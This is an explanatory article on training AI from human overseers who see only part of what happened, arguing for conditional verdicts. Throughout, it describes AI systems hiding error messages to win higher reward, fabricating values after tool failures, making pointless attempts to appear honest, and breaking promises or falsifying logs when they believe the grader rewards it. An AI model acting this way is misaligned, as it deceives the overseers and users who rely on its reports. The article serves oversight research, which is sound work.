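# Asking AI overseers for conditional verdicts when part of the situation is hidden

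## The problem of judging an AI whose situation is partly hidden

AI developers rely on people to judge whether their systems behave well, both in training and in testing. These people often see only part of what happened. They read an answer but not the web pages behind it, or a log but not the commands that produced it. A developer can ask them for one overall judgment, which leaves them to guess at the missing part. Or the developer can ask for a separate judgment on each thing that might have happened, and find out afterwards which one applies. The two methods can give different training signals and so produce different AIs.

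A person whose judgment developers use to train or assess an AI is an *overseer*, and the judgment is a *verdict*.

### How human verdicts train an AI

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect people's preferences between its answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The first model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This adjustment changes the model's *policy*, the learned rule by which it chooses its actions.

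Overseers mostly give comparisons. They see two answers and say which is better, sometimes on a scale of five or eight points, which developers often reduce to a plain choice before training. They can also rate a single answer from 1 to 5, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. To get from choices to scores, the usual reward model relies on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an overseer prefers A is

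$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a four-point lead raises it to about 98%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Nothing in this procedure checks the overseer. If people prefer a certain kind of answer because they cannot see what is wrong with it, the reward model learns that preference like any other. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the one it is compared with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) goes further, arguing that human approval does not indicate correctness for work that is hard to supervise, so training on approval is not enough.

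RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish a model. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they reward correct answers directly, and AI models supply some of the feedback that people used to give. Using AI feedback does not remove the difficulty, because an AI judge that reads only the final answer has no more information than a person would about how that answer was produced.

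### What overseers do not see

The *observation* is what the overseer sees. A *hidden state* is a fact about the AI's situation or actions that is relevant to the verdict but that the overseer cannot see.

Much of the hidden information comes from tools. An AI may search the web or query a database in the background, and the user reads only the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the pages it drew on, under a privacy policy that lets OpenAI train on such ratings.

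Suppose a bank's assistant tells a customer, "The current balance is $4,182.30." The customer cannot tell whether the account service returned that figure or returned something unusable and the model made the figure up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of case with 1,024 items in which the model was forced to call a tool that returned nothing usable. On the 688 items where the tool was supposed to be able to answer, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, meaning that the model asserted a value it had no basis for, or declined and gave a false reason. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. It was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned a redacted value. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old one by late 2026, but the failure also occurred in three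 others.

Refusals can be just as hard to judge. "I am not able to access account balances" is honest if the assistant has no tool for doing so, but false if it has one that broke. Sethi and colleagues gave their AI judge the tool's official description along with the response, because without it the judge could only guess whether the refusal was honest.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found something similar in longer tasks. They had four AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) work with real files and databases, and broke a tool at a chosen point. Across 2,100 such runs, the share that ended in a confident wrong answer ranged from about 6% for the best agent to 26% for the worst. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it had received only half the rows. Anyone who saw only the report would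 have thought the run had succeeded. In many of these runs, the agent itself seems to have accepted the bad data without noticing anything wrong, which makes it harder to decide how harshly to judge it.

Other facts are available, but nobody has time to look at them. Lang and colleagues expect real systems to produce logs of thousands of lines. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions the case of an overseer who can see a whole program but can't tell from reading it whether it will run.

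The same agenda notes that an auditor may have to review a suspicious action that an AI took while handling privileged or highly sensitive material that the auditor is not allowed to read. UK AISI suggests using software to redact or paraphrase this material. The review could then go ahead, but the auditor would still not see whatever the software removed.

And some facts do not exist yet. Whether advice was good may depend on what happens after the person follows it.

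These gaps differ in what it would take to fill them. An overseer could get through a long log with more time or an expert's help. A confidential file may be open to a colleague with clearance but permanently closed to the overseer. Nobody can observe a future outcome until it happens.

### The empty log

Lang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small example. A user asks an AI to install some software, and the overseer sees only a log of messages. The AI can add `2>/dev/null` to its command, which discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log stays empty, just as it would if the AI had never tried.

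The values below are illustrative. Each is a *return*, the total value of everything that happened in one episode of the AI's behaviour. In the original, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden one is worth −5 minus a further penalty of unspecified size.

| What happened | What the log shows | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tried, failed and left the error visible | An error message | −1 |
| The AI tried, failed and hid the error | Nothing | −5 |
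| The AI did not try | Nothing | 0 |

Hiding the error is worst because it leaves the user with a failed installation and no warning. The table omits successful installations because they print a success message whether or not the AI was discarding errors, so they cause no confusion.

A developer who wants a verdict on the empty log could put either of two questions to the overseer:

- "Here is the log. How good was the AI's behaviour?"
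- "Suppose the AI tried, failed and hid the error. How good was its behaviour? Now suppose it did not try. How good was it then?"

The answer to the first question is an *unconditional verdict*, a single judgment based on the observation alone. It depends on the overseer's *belief*, the probabilities they assign to the hidden states after seeing the log. A trusting overseer will give a number near 0 and a suspicious one a number near −5. Training applies the same number to both behaviours, because both produce the same log. This matters most for an AI that has just failed. It gets −1 if it shows the error, and the score for an empty log if it hides the error. If that score is above −1, training favours hiding, a result that Lang and colleagues derive from a formal model of the overseer's beliefs.

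The other question asks for *conditional verdicts*. Each is the judgment the overseer gives when it assumes a named case is true, before anyone has told it which case is actually true. For the empty log, the conditional verdicts are −5 and 0. A *case* is one of the mutually exclusive groups into which the questioner sorts the possible hidden states. Each case in the example has only one hidden state, but a real installation can fail in dozens of ways, and the questioner would have to decide which of them belong together.

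Conditional verdicts can also be comparisons, the form most feedback takes. An overseer might be asked whether the run with the empty log was better than a run whose log shows an error. If overseers suppose that the empty log conceals a failure, the run with the visible error scores four points higher, and by the Bradley–Terry formula they should prefer it about 98% of the time. If they suppose that the AI did not try, the run with the empty log scores one point higher, and they should prefer it about 73% of the time. The preference reverses between the two cases, so an overseer who must choose without naming a case has to give one answer for both.

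An *informed verdict* is the judgment an overseer gives after seeing the true state, which in the example means the full command history. It is the natural standard for assessing the other two verdicts. In the example, the informed verdict is −5 or 0, and it equals the conditional verdict for the same case only because the overseer is given one fixed set of values. Real people may judge a situation differently when they imagine it than when they know it is real, and Voudouris and colleagues list limited counterfactual reasoning as another of their five bottlenecks.

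A verdict can change a lot once the judge learns what was hidden. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people recruited online shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. One chatbot had been trained on ratings given before the outcome was known, with a language model playing the shopper. Its average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. Another had been trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, and its average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71.

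The participants gave an unconditional verdict and then an informed one. They were not asked a conditional question, such as "If this television turns out not to be 8K, how would you rate the advice?" It is hard to know whether their rating would have been close to 2.65, because someone who has just learned that they bought the wrong television may be harsher than someone who imagines it. No published experiment appears to have collected both conditional and informed verdicts from human overseers of an AI, so most of the evidence has to come from other settings.

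### Two meanings of "resolved against the truth"

Conditional verdicts can't be used for training until someone establishes which case was true and applies the verdict given for it, a step called *resolution*. Suppose an overseer has given −5 for a hidden error and 0 for no attempt. An engineer then finds `2>/dev/null` in the command history, followed by a failed installation, so the −5 goes into training. The engineer still doesn't know whether −5 was the right score.

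People also talk of a judgment resolving as a bet or forecast does, when the truth shows whether it was right. If the overseer had said "there is a 70% chance that the AI hid an error", the command history would bear directly on that statement, and one could use many logs to check how accurate the overseer's percentages were. A verdict on the revenue total in the study by Kaynar and colleagues also resolves this way. The rows add up to 48,750, so a verdict that the agent's answer was correct is wrong.

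Having an answer to check against also makes judges more consistent. Kaynar and colleagues had two AI judges mark final answers against the known right answer, and the judges agreed on 94% of them. The same judges agreed on only 67% of runs when sorting them by type of misbehaviour, such as drifting off the task or retrying in a loop. They had no answer key for the sorting, though it required only description and no value judgments.

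Value judgments can be resolved only by selecting one. Two overseers might read the same command history and agree on every fact in it, yet one gives the hidden error −5 and the other gives it −2. They differ over how much worse concealment is than plain failure, and more logs would not settle that disagreement. Lambert, writing about what preference data can measure, cites Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", which applies here with little change. The UK AISI agenda assumes that an AI's outputs have some quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it immediately. That is reasonable for code, which either runs or does not. It is much less clear what knowledge, even in theory, would make −5 correct and −2 an error.

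We could score the shoppers' first rating as a forecast of their second, and it would be wrong by about a point. That would only test a prediction about what a person will later say, and the later rating would still be a value judgment with nothing to check it against. The overseer's single number for the empty log similarly combines a guess about whether the AI hid an error, which can be checked, with values, which cannot. A reader cannot tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

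## What a single overall verdict mixes together

Lang and colleagues give a formula for how an overseer's guess and values combine into a single number. We can use it to work out what an AI will learn from such verdicts and how much a developer can infer from them about the overseer's values.

### Verdicts as weighted averages

In their model, $s$ stands for the whole sequence of states in one episode, $G(s)$ for its return and $B(s \mid o)$ for the probability that the overseer gives that episode after seeing observation $o$. The verdict is the average return, weighted by those probabilities:

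$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Suppose the overseer sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI hid an error. The verdict is $0.1 \times (-5) + 0.9 \times 0 = -0.5$. This is higher than the −1 for a visible error, so the AI scores higher by hiding an error as long as the overseer's suspicion is below 20%. At 20%, the empty log also scores −1.

The same calculation works for all observations at once. Put the beliefs in a matrix $B$, with a row for each observation (error message, empty log) and a column for each episode (visible error, hidden error, no attempt), and multiply it by the returns:

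$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The feedback depends on beliefs and values only through this product, $B \cdot G$, so an overseer who thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden error, but valued it at only −1, would also give the empty log −0.5.

If the overseer compares runs instead, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the verdicts into the probability of preferring one run to another. At 10% suspicion, the overseer prefers the run with the empty log to the run with the visible error about 62% of the time. From enough such choices, the reward model recovers the verdicts, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. Ordinary RLHF therefore maximises a policy's average verdict, which Lang and colleagues write as $J_{\text{obs}}$, but the developer wanted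 to maximise its average return, $J$.

The model has only one overseer, but real datasets pool many people's choices, which in this example strengthens the incentive to hide errors. Suppose 10% of overseers are certain that the AI hid an error and the other 90% are certain that it did not try. The suspicious overseers choose the visible error 98% of the time, and the others choose the empty log 73% of the time. Together they choose the empty log 66% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.66 points in the reward model instead of 0.5. Hiding an error would now earn more reward than showing it until about 32% of overseers were suspicious. Each choice counts as one vote, so the suspicious minority cannot convey how much worse it thinks a hidden error is.

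Real people do not compute expected values either. Lang and colleagues admit this, but they consider their assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Liang and colleagues separately object that the model counts only what happens during the interaction, not later effects on the user.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An episode's overestimation error is how far the verdict exceeds the return, and its underestimation error is how far the verdict falls short of it. If the verdict is too high, the underestimation error is zero, and vice versa. At 10% suspicion, the overseer overestimates a hidden failure by 4.5 points and underestimates an AI that did not try by 0.5 points.

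Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults, each by comparison with a reference policy, which is normally the best one available. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its average verdict are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its average return are both lower. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole one-hour meeting on last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough. The supervisor ends up better informed, but there is no time left to plan.

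Neither definition refers to the AI's intentions, so an AI that learned by trial and error to discard error messages would still show deceptive inflation if overseers scored it higher as a result.

Both faults can occur with the empty log. At 10% suspicion, the AI learns to hide errors. At 40%, the empty log scores −2, so hiding errors no longer improves the AI's score. But an AI that is right not to try, perhaps because the machine cannot run the software, also gets −2. It can raise its score to −1 by making a hopeless attempt and showing the error.

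No level of suspicion solves this, because the empty log would need to score below −1 to discourage hiding failures and above −1 to discourage pointless attempts. When suspicion is below 20%, a hidden failure scores higher than a visible one, and when it is above 20%, a visible failure scores higher than not trying. Lang and colleagues show that the problem does not come from their assumptions about how people choose. In their example with three outcomes, two of which look the same, ordinary RLHF produces an inferior policy whichever observation the overseer prefers.

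Their main theorem is that if this kind of training produces a policy that is not truly the best, and a truly best policy gets a lower average verdict, then the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one. The theorem assumes that an episode always produces the same observation, that overseers choose as the model describes, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest average verdict.

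The proof is short. In any episode, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the verdict minus the return. Averaging over all the episodes that a policy $\pi$ produces gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

where $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ are the average overestimation and underestimation errors. The learned policy has a higher average verdict than the best policy and a lower average return, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which can only happen if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. Higher overestimation together with a higher verdict is deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation together with a lower return is overjustification.

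This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how often RLHF goes wrong. It does narrow down what a developer should look for to cases where the AI suppressed evidence, whether of bad luck or of its own mistakes, or sacrificed too much to display evidence.

### Two installation examples

The running example simplifies one that Lang and colleagues work out in full. An AI installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, failing subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts a further penalty r.

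| After installing the drivers, the AI | What the log shows about CUDA | Return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | Nothing | 1 |
| installs CUDA successfully | A success message | 11 |
| fails and leaves the error visible | An error message | −4 |
| fails and hides the error | Nothing | −4 − r |

If the overseer assigns probability $h$ to a hidden error, a log with nothing about CUDA scores $1 - h(5+r)$. This beats −4, the score for a visible failure, whenever $h$ is below $5/(5+r)$. With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%, so an overseer who thought a hidden error was by far the likelier explanation could still score the log above a visible failure. The threshold is the number of points lost through a visible failure divided by the number lost through a hidden one, both measured from the score for a success. Moderate suspicion therefore deters hiding only if the overseer thinks concealment is much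 worse than visible failure.

Trying to install CUDA is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third. In that case, an overseer who is suspicious enough will lead training to the right policy, which is to attempt the installation and leave any error visible. If the chance is lower, the AI should stop after installing the drivers, but ordinary RLHF cannot teach it to stop unless the chance is zero. An attempt with error messages turned off produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so on average it looks better than stopping.

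Greater suspicion replaces this mistake with another. With a 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion and r = 1, stopping is worth 1 but scores −4.4. An attempt with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and its average score is also −2.5. The AI therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the error message proves that it hid nothing.

In the other example, the AI installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer prints only errors, so no output is a good sign. A verbose option confirms success, but in a long log that the overseer would rather not read. The appendix formulas correspond to a value of 5 for a success with no output, 5 − r for a success with the log, and −1 for a failure. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the default installation is worth 2 on average, the verbose one 1.5, and not trying 0.

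Training never selects the default installation, whatever the overseer believes. An AI that doesn't try to install NumPy always produces the silent log, whereas an AI that uses the default produces it only when the installation succeeds. If the overseer thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, the AI learns to skip the installation and be credited for it anyway. Below 30%, it learns to use the verbose option.

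### What feedback leaves open when beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows the overseer's beliefs cannot always infer returns from the verdicts and then score each training episode from its full command history.

Suppose the developer knows that the overseer's suspicion is exactly 10% and that the empty log scored −0.5. If $x$ is the value of a hidden error and $y$ the value of not trying, then

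$$0.1x + 0.9y = -0.5$$

The true values, −5 and 0, fit this equation. So do 4 and −1, the values of an overseer who liked hidden errors. Both overseers would make the same choices between logs, so more data would not help distinguish them. An AI trained on the wrong pair of values would hide errors whenever it could. Conditional verdicts avoid this problem because the overseer gives $x$ and $y$ separately.

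The false values are 9 higher than the true ones for the hidden error and 1 lower for not trying. This change does not affect the verdict because $0.1 \times 9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. The *kernel* of $B$, written $\ker B$, is the set of all changes to $G$ that leave every verdict the same.

Some of these changes may be impossible. In the model, an episode's return is the sum of rewards for the states it passes through, so episodes that share states have linked returns. Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that turns rewards for states into returns for episodes, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ the set of all returns it can produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a developer who has unlimited comparisons and knows $B$ can determine $G$ only up to a constant and a member of

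$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

which they call the *ambiguity*. If the only member is zero, the feedback determines everything that matters for choosing a policy.

This happens in the NumPy example. Other logs, which the overseer can read without doubt, show the value of a failure and of installing Python, and therefore the value of installing Python and stopping. The only unknown is the value of a silent success. If an overseer who is 90% sure of success scores the silent log 4.5 points above Python alone, a silent success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

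The CUDA example remains ambiguous because of the successful installations. A success message looks the same whether or not the AI turned off error messages, so feedback reveals only a weighted average of the values of those two kinds of success. A reward model could give a huge reward to success with error messages turned off and a correspondingly low one to ordinary success, and still fit every choice the overseer made. An AI trained on it would always turn off error messages, hiding its failures. In another constructed case, some of the values that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

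Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations of both examples. A simulated overseer with known beliefs supplied choice probabilities for 28 pairs of episodes. One reward model learned from these probabilities in the ordinary way, and another had the overseer's beliefs built in. The researchers then computed the best policy under each reward model, with r = 1. All ten training runs in each setting gave the same policy.

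| Example | Chance of success | Overseer's belief about silence | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | Beliefs built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden error | Try, errors visible | Try, errors hidden | Try, errors hidden |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden error | Stop | Try, errors visible | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% silent success | Default | Do not try | Default |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% silent success | Default | Verbose | Default |

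Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings. Building in the beliefs gave the best policy in three, but failed in one CUDA setting because of the ambiguity among successful installations. The other CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck, so the theory would have guaranteed only the two NumPy results.

### The case for a single verdict

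An average is not in itself a mistake. Lang and colleagues prove that if overseers know the AI's policy and how its environment works, and update their beliefs perfectly, their average verdict on the policy equals its average return. Their overestimates and underestimates cancel out. They could even give correct feedback without looking at any logs, by calculating the policy's average return.

Suppose an AI receives 1,000 installation tasks. In 900 of them the software cannot run, and the AI rightly does not try. In the other 100 it tries and fails. The table compares an AI that always shows its errors with one that always hides them, and assumes that the overseer knows which is which.

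| | Always shows errors | Always hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of empty logs | 900 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that hide an error | 0% | 10% |
| Verdict on an empty log | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average verdict over all tasks | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Average return over all tasks | −0.1 | −0.5 |

A developer choosing between these two finished AIs would make the right choice from single verdicts. Single verdicts require only one question per log, and nobody has to find out what happened in any particular case. This is a considerable advantage when the true state is hard to establish or nobody will ever know it.

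Training is different because it scores one episode at a time. Take the AI that always hides its errors, and an overseer who correctly believes that 10% of its empty logs conceal one. If the AI shows an error, it gets −1 instead of −0.5, so training reinforces hiding. If the AI had started out honest, the overseer would correctly have given its empty logs 0, and its first hidden error would have scored 0 instead of −1. So the overseer can be exactly right about the AI at every stage and still reward it for hiding. Concealment lowers the score of every empty log, but hiding an error still raises the score of the episode in which it happens.

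Overseers' beliefs also lag behind the model, because a reward model reflects what people believed when they made their comparisons, and the policy then changes under training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took copies of one model from an early and a late stage of training and gave them different beliefs about what their grader rewarded. The early copies broke an explicit promise 40% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% if they believed it rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for the late copies, which broke the promise 9% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify a log. An overseer familiar with the early model would have had a poor idea of when to trust the late one.

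People's beliefs about an AI are also easy to shift. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the short road, and someone who doubts this should prefer the longer one. Priming human participants about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. These beliefs were about what the agent could do rather than about hidden facts, but they affected the judgment in the same way. In simulations, the best policies usually came from labellers whose beliefs were close to what the agent could achieve after training, which a labeller would have to predict before the training took place.

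### Modelling what overseers believe

The main alternative to asking overseers different questions is to keep the single verdict and interpret it better. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with an old experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A developer who knew what the viewers believed could apply that feedback to grasping the ball, which is what they meant to reward.

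Lang and Forré model beliefs about a limited set of features, because nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of computer states. In one example, an evaluator judges blocks of code by four features: whether the code has a vulnerability, whether it has a syntax error, how simple it is and whether it is valid. One of the blocks contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and is even compatible with the evaluator liking them.

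The problem disappears if the evaluator also sees a block whose vulnerability is obvious. The developer can compare that block's score with the score of one the evaluator believes to be valid and safe, and the difference is the value of a vulnerability. The evaluator still misses the other vulnerability, but the developer now knows how to score it. More generally, the method works if the features of every possible episode are combinations of features that the evaluator believes to be present in some observation. For the empty log, this means overseers would have to see some cases where they realise the AI hid an error.

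The developer also needs to know the overseer's beliefs, at least approximately. The earlier paper by Lang and colleagues shows that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Lang and Forré relax the requirement further. The developer can use a different model of the overseer, provided that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and that it leaves no ambiguity itself.

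Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from an AI. One version of the AI would read only what the overseer saw, and the developer would train a simple scoring function on its internal representations to predict the overseer's verdicts. The developer would then attach the same function to a version that reads the full record. For this to work, the restricted version must misunderstand things in the same way as the overseer. To achieve this, they propose using an earlier, weaker stage of the AI, or a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator". They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. An AI may imitate a person's mistaken answer while its internal representations still reflect the truth.

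The proposal is simpler when the missing information couldn't be recovered by any amount of intelligence, as with the empty log. The same AI can then play both roles. The procedure is almost ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only the overseer's observations while it learns from the verdicts, and receives full records only afterwards, when it scores the AI's behaviour.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods of modelling beliefs are impractical for open-ended work because someone must specify the possible beliefs by hand. They instead train a monitor to read the AI's full record and report deception, and a separate verifier checks the reports. This avoids modelling the overseer, but the verifier must be accurate enough that false reports do not score better than true ones.

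A related problem arises when the learning system, rather than the overseer, has to guess the hidden state. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) derive a bound on the error in the rewards that such a system learns from comparisons. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but another part comes from the system's inaccurate model of its environment, and more comparisons do not remove it. Nor do they remove the error caused by an overseer's mistaken beliefs. If the overseer's suspicion is 10% when it should be 30%, more comparisons will only give a more precise estimate of the score that the mistaken suspicion produces for the empty log, which is −0.5.

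## How conditional verdicts work and what they recover

The procedure for collecting and using conditional verdicts has five steps:

1. The developer lists the cases that could have produced the observation. For the empty log, these are "the AI tried, failed and hid the error" and "the AI did not try".
2. The overseer supposes that each case in turn is true and gives a verdict on it.
3. The developer stores the verdicts in a table.
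4. Someone with access to the hidden state, such as an engineer who can read the command history, establishes which case was true.
5. The developer passes the verdict for that case, and no other, to the training process as the score for the episode.

Applied to the running example, the procedure gives these scores:

| What happened | Return | Single verdict, 10% suspicion | Single verdict, 40% suspicion | Conditional verdict |
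|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, error visible | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Failed, error hidden | −5 | −0.5 | −2 | −5 |
| Did not try | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |

The single verdicts reward either hiding errors or making pointless attempts, but the conditional verdicts reward neither. Under these, a hidden failure scores four points less than a visible one, however likely the overseer thought the failure was, and an AI that was right not to try loses nothing.

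The verdict on the case that turned out to be false does not affect the episode's score, but it is still useful. If the AI did not try to hide an error, the developer can keep the −5 and apply it to a later episode in which the AI did hide one.

A reward model that learns from conditional verdicts has to receive the case as well as the log. If it receives only the log, its training data will contain some empty logs scored −5 and others scored 0, and the best it can do is predict their average. When 10% of empty logs conceal an error, that average is −0.5, and hiding errors is again advantageous. So a person or program has to establish the true case for every episode the reward model scores, including those no overseer looked at.

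### Why more questions leave less ambiguity

Lang and colleagues do not discuss conditional verdicts. The derivation below is not in their paper, but it uses their theorem that feedback determines returns only up to a constant and the ambiguity, $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$.

Let $z$ be a case, $B(z \mid o)$ the probability the overseer gives it after seeing observation $o$, and $B(s \mid o, z)$ the probability they give an episode $s$ when they suppose that the case is true. The conditional verdict is the average return under that supposition:

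$$V(o, z) = \sum_s B(s \mid o, z)\, G(s)$$

Asking by case replaces each row of the belief matrix $B$ with several finer rows, one for each case. Call the new matrix $B_{\text{case}}$. Each old row is an average of the new ones that replaced it:

$$B(s \mid o) = \sum_z B(z \mid o)\, B(s \mid o, z)$$

Now take any change to the returns that leaves every conditional verdict the same. It must also leave every average of those verdicts the same, so it leaves the single verdicts the same too. Everything in the kernel of $B_{\text{case}}$ is therefore in the kernel of $B$, and

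$$\ker B_{\text{case}} \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma \;\subseteq\; \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

The ambiguity can shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow. If each case contains a single episode, each row of $B_{\text{case}}$ has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. For the three outcomes in the running example,

$$
B_{\text{case}}\, G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
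\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The kernel contains only zero, so no ambiguity remains. This is the same result as for an overseer who sees everything.

Single verdicts fall short because $B$ has too few rows. Lang and colleagues prove that if each episode always produces the same observation and two episodes share one, $B$ has fewer rows than columns and therefore a nonzero kernel. In the full version of their driver example, eight episodes produce only five different logs, three of which have two explanations each. Asking about both explanations of those three logs raises the number of verdicts from five to eight, one per episode.

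The developer also no longer needs to know even approximately what the overseer believes. When each case contains one episode, the overseer has nothing to guess, and the developer can read the returns directly from the table.

Conditional questions work even for a possibility that the overseer has ruled out. An overseer who is certain that the AI did not try will score the empty log 0 however good or bad they think hidden errors are, but can still answer "Suppose it did hide one. How good was that?" In Lang and Forré's coding example, a developer could return to the block that the evaluator wrongly thought was safe and ask for a verdict supposing it has a vulnerability, instead of adding a block whose vulnerability is obvious. In their model, this gives the same equation as the extra block, and the difference between the two verdicts on the original block is the value of a vulnerability.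 The evaluator never has to spot a vulnerability, but someone else must find it before the right verdict can apply.

### Two installations that leave the same log

Conditional questions also remove the ambiguity among successful installations in the driver example, where the log looks perfectly clear.

Suppose the overseer thinks that the AI had turned off error messages in 20% of successful installations. If $a$ is the value of a success with messages on and $b$ the value of a success with messages off, the verdict on a success message shows only that

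$$0.8a + 0.2b = 11$$

The true values, 11 and 11, fit this equation, but so do 1 and 51. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success, and hiding a failure loses one extra point. With the false values, an attempt appears to be worth 23 on average with messages off and −1.5 with messages on. The true averages are 3 and 3.5, so the false values favour the wrong choice.

The overseer's answers to two conditional questions leave only one possibility. The overseer answers 11 when it supposes that the AI left error messages on, and also when it supposes that the AI turned them off.

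A real overseer might answer 11 and 9, because turning off error messages was reckless even though nothing went wrong. A single verdict would combine these into 10.6, and the developer couldn't tell that the overseer disapproved of anything. But the developer has to think to ask, and a success message doesn't prompt them to ask what happened the way an empty log does.

### What the answers must satisfy

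The derivation assumes that all of the overseer's answers come from one set of values. If an overseer scores a hidden error −5 when the only alternative is that the AI did not try, but −3 when the list also includes something much worse, no single $G$ fits both answers.

The developer can check for some kinds of incoherence. A coherent overseer's single verdict equals the average of their conditional verdicts, weighted by the probabilities they give the cases:

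$$V(o) = \sum_z B(z \mid o)\, V(o, z)$$

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides an error, and scores the log −5 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Its overall score for the log should be −0.5. If it gives −2 instead, at least one of its answers is wrong, though we can't tell which from this check alone.

Overseers must also understand the cases as the developer does. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) models people whose view of what is possible differs from that of the person questioning them. It discusses an experiment about Linda, a woman described as outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although the first cannot be more likely than the second. One explanation is that they read "bank teller"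 as "bank teller and not a feminist". An overseer could similarly read "the AI tried and failed" as "the AI tried, failed and reported it", and give a verdict that is far too mild for a hidden failure.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use bets to find out how a person understands such statements. If someone believes that A implies B, a bet that pays out when B is true should be no more attractive to them if it also pays out when A is true. A developer could offer an overseer a bet that pays if "the AI tried and failed", then offer to make it also pay if "the AI tried, failed and hid the error". An overseer who would pay extra for this does not think that the first description covers hidden errors, and the developer should reword it. Bets could also reveal cases that the overseer thinks overlap, which matters because it is unclear which verdict should count if two cases can both be true.

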